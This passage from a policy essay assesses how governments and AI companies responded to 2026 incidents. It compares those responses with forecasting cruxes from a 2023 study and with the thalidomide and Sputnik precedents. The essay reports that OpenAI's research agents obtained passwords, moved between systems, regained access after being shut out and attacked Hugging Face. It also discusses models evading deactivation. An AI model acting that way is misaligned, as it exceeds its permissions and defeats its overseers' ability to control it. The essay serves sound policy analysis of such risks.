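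None of these proposals was law by early December. Their prospects improved when the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. It still describes the scope and timing of any laws as uncertain, because a Republican president can veto them.

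The poll is good evidence that the public can react strongly to AI, as Blake and Hank expected, but weaker evidence that people were reacting to the danger of losing control. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, which use a lot of electricity and water. These restrictions might slow AI development, or they might only move the data centres to another state.

### Rules across borders

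The European Union has gone furthest in making its rules compulsory. Since August the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, including through fines. The requirements apply to every company that sells such models in Europe, wherever it is based. But the law predates the 2026 incidents, so it isn't evidence that warnings lead to regulation. A company can also still train a dangerous research model elsewhere if it doesn't offer the model to European customers.

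China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the talks would begin by November. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published in The Straits Times before Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting on 18 and 19 November, found experts fairly hopeful about the channel but unsure what it would cover. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by accident, for example, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate.

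A channel like this could prevent a war, but it doesn't restrain anyone's AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, thought an AI arms-control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also suggested that Trump felt free to talk because he believed America was ahead. If so, the government's willingness to cooperate depends on having a lead, much as Anthropic's willingness to pause does.

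The table compares the main responses on the last three steps.

| Response | Who can act | Whom it binds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for its largest run |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI | 11 days |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI | As long as OpenAI keeps it |
| Anthropic's pauses | Anthropic | Anthropic | Several weeks |
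| White House accord | The companies that signed | Nobody in law | No fixed end, with first deadlines in December and January |
| US-China channel and talks | The two governments | No developer | No fixed end |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Developers that sell in the EU | Until the EU changes the law |
| Bills in Congress | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Not in force |

### The questions for 2030

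Participants in the 2023 study considered which responses would change their minds. They forecast 37 possible cruxes, most of them about what will have happened by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues print the exact wording, so readers can compare the cruxes with events so far.

| Question | What has to happen by 2030 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required testing | The US government implements "regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed" | Not met |
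| Enforced pause | "Enforced international agreements" stop or pause AI capabilities research for at least six months | Not met |
| Intergovernmental body | A body with at least $20 million a year, including the US and China, works on "promoting and verifying adherence to a set of standards" | Not met by the planned talks |
| Autonomous replication | METR or a similar project concludes that leading models can plan their own copying, "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated" | Not established by the incidents |
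| Shutdown after power-seeking | Developers try to disable a system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power, for example by hacking | Probably met |
| Warning shot | AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | Not met |

Of the three policy questions, the one on required testing may be the closest to a yes, since a bill with that purpose already exists. The one on an enforced pause is the furthest, because every pause in 2026 was shorter than six months and no government enforced one. For the question on an intergovernmental body, experts from alignment organisations would also have to agree that the body's leaders understood existential risk well.

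The incidents involved some of what the replication question describes. OpenAI's agents obtained passwords, moved between systems and regained access after the company had shut them out. However, OpenAI could still withdraw the model, and the question requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities under realistic conditions. The question was one of the study's best cruxes, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

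The shutdown question has the strongest case for being answered yes. OpenAI withdrew the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and the question lists autonomous hacking as a power-seeking behaviour. The model's cost isn't public, but a leading research model very likely cost more than $10 million. Someone could object that the agents were taking a hacking test during the attack, or that withdrawing a model isn't quite the same as disabling it.

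That argument over wording illustrates a problem that Rosenberg and colleagues describe. A participant who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely may expect nearly every "yes" to be harmless and only technically correct, while a worried participant imagines an AI resisting a powerful government. The two participants can then predict that a "yes" would change their estimates of the risk by different amounts, even if they would react identically to the actual event. For this reason, a "yes" for OpenAI's research model might change few minds.

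Participants also spent only about ten minutes on each of the three policy questions in the table, compared with about an hour on a few others, including autonomous replication and a broader question about American AI policy. Even the skeptics, who expected society to respond, did not rank that response among the cruxes most likely to change their minds. Their highest-ranked cruxes were about lethal technology and harmful power-seeking.

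None of the incidents described here was the kind of warning shot the study covered. Baker Botts notes that the AI companies' recent reports disclose no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. A second question in the study was about escalating warning shots, where the first stage required 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage within three days, and the second required ten times either amount within the following three years. Events in 2026 have not reached the first stage either.

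The responses in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what governments would do after AI had killed thousands of people. The LEAP panelists who expected protective mandates after such a disaster could still be right, as could people who think a disaster of that size would come too late.

### Thalidomide and Sputnik

Earlier shocks give some idea of when a warning leads to lasting restraint. In 1961 doctors linked thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women had taken, to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Most of these children were outside the United States, where Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve the drug. Congress nevertheless passed a law in October 1962 that gave the FDA more control over trials and required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked, a requirement that still applies.

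The law passed quickly in part because people had already done much of the work. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and had a bill struggling in Congress. FDA officials had been developing stricter ways of judging drugs during the 1950s, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter shows in *Reputation and Power* (2010), so the agency already knew how to use the extra power it gained from the shock.

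The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 had almost the opposite effect. Americans realised that a rocket able to put a satellite in orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to their cities, and the country responded to this warning about dangerous technology by building more of it. Within a year Congress had passed a law to fund scientific education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. The historian Walter McDougall argues in *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985) that Sputnik led the American government to direct technological change on a much larger scale.

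Both shocks were easy to recognise, and the government had the authority to act on each. They differed in the disadvantages of being cautious. An American drug company lost little to foreign competitors by testing its products properly, because those competitors had to meet the same standard to sell in America. In 1957, slowing down looked dangerous because it would have left the Soviet Union further ahead.

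When a company's AI product harms its own customers, the case resembles thalidomide. An accident that reveals what a rival could do resembles Sputnik, and would intensify the competition for strategic advantage that Zoe worried about in 2023.

A different scandal in late 2026 suggests that the Sputnik response is still easy to provoke. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. As Lau and colleagues recount, the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips abroad. A week later it restricted trade with seven Southeast Asian companies. The department may already have been preparing these measures, but it acted within weeks because it already had the authority, and it was acting against a competitor. No American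 agency had comparable authority to stop OpenAI from training a model.

The comparison also suggests that people who want restraint could build oversight institutions before a larger accident. The FDA had staff, procedures and the power to reject drugs before thalidomide became a scandal. The auditors and evaluators that AI companies are now appointing could play a similar role if a later law gave them power over training. Without such preparation, a government might spend its brief period of public support deciding who should be in charge.

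### Whether the responses are growing

A skeptic can argue that these responses were proportionate to the harm, or even somewhat stronger than it warranted. Nobody died in the incidents, yet OpenAI delayed its research at great cost and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Six large companies signed an accord, members of Congress wrote several bills, and more than half of voters said the subject mattered to their vote. If a few break-ins led to all this in five months, a disaster that killed 10,000 people would presumably lead to far more. On this reading, the 2026 measures were weak because the incidents did little damage.

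A critic can answer that every restriction on training in the United States was voluntary and that the companies ended theirs within weeks. OpenAI shelved one model and released another in November. Anthropic had dropped its firmest promise before the incidents began. The president opposed restraint, and the strongest bills were still in committee. The critic would add that AI companies kept improving their models throughout, so a response as slow as legislation may never catch up.

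The critic's account fits what happened better, because the responses grew mainly in the first two steps. More people recognised the danger, and companies used the authority they already had over their own work. Efforts to bind competitors made much less progress, and no one has yet had to keep a restriction that hurt their own interests while a rival moved ahead.

This doesn't refute the skeptic's prediction about larger harms, but the prediction depends on those harms arriving gradually. A government that becomes stricter with each accident can prevent a catastrophe if several serious accidents happen first. If the next failure after Hugging Face is irreversible, stricter regulation would come too late.

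The accord will provide a modest test sooner than that, since its signatories should have outside auditors and minimum standards for their controls by February 2027. An auditor may then find that a company can't reliably control a model. If the company wants to continue training because a rival is close behind, the accord can't make it stop, because it is voluntary.
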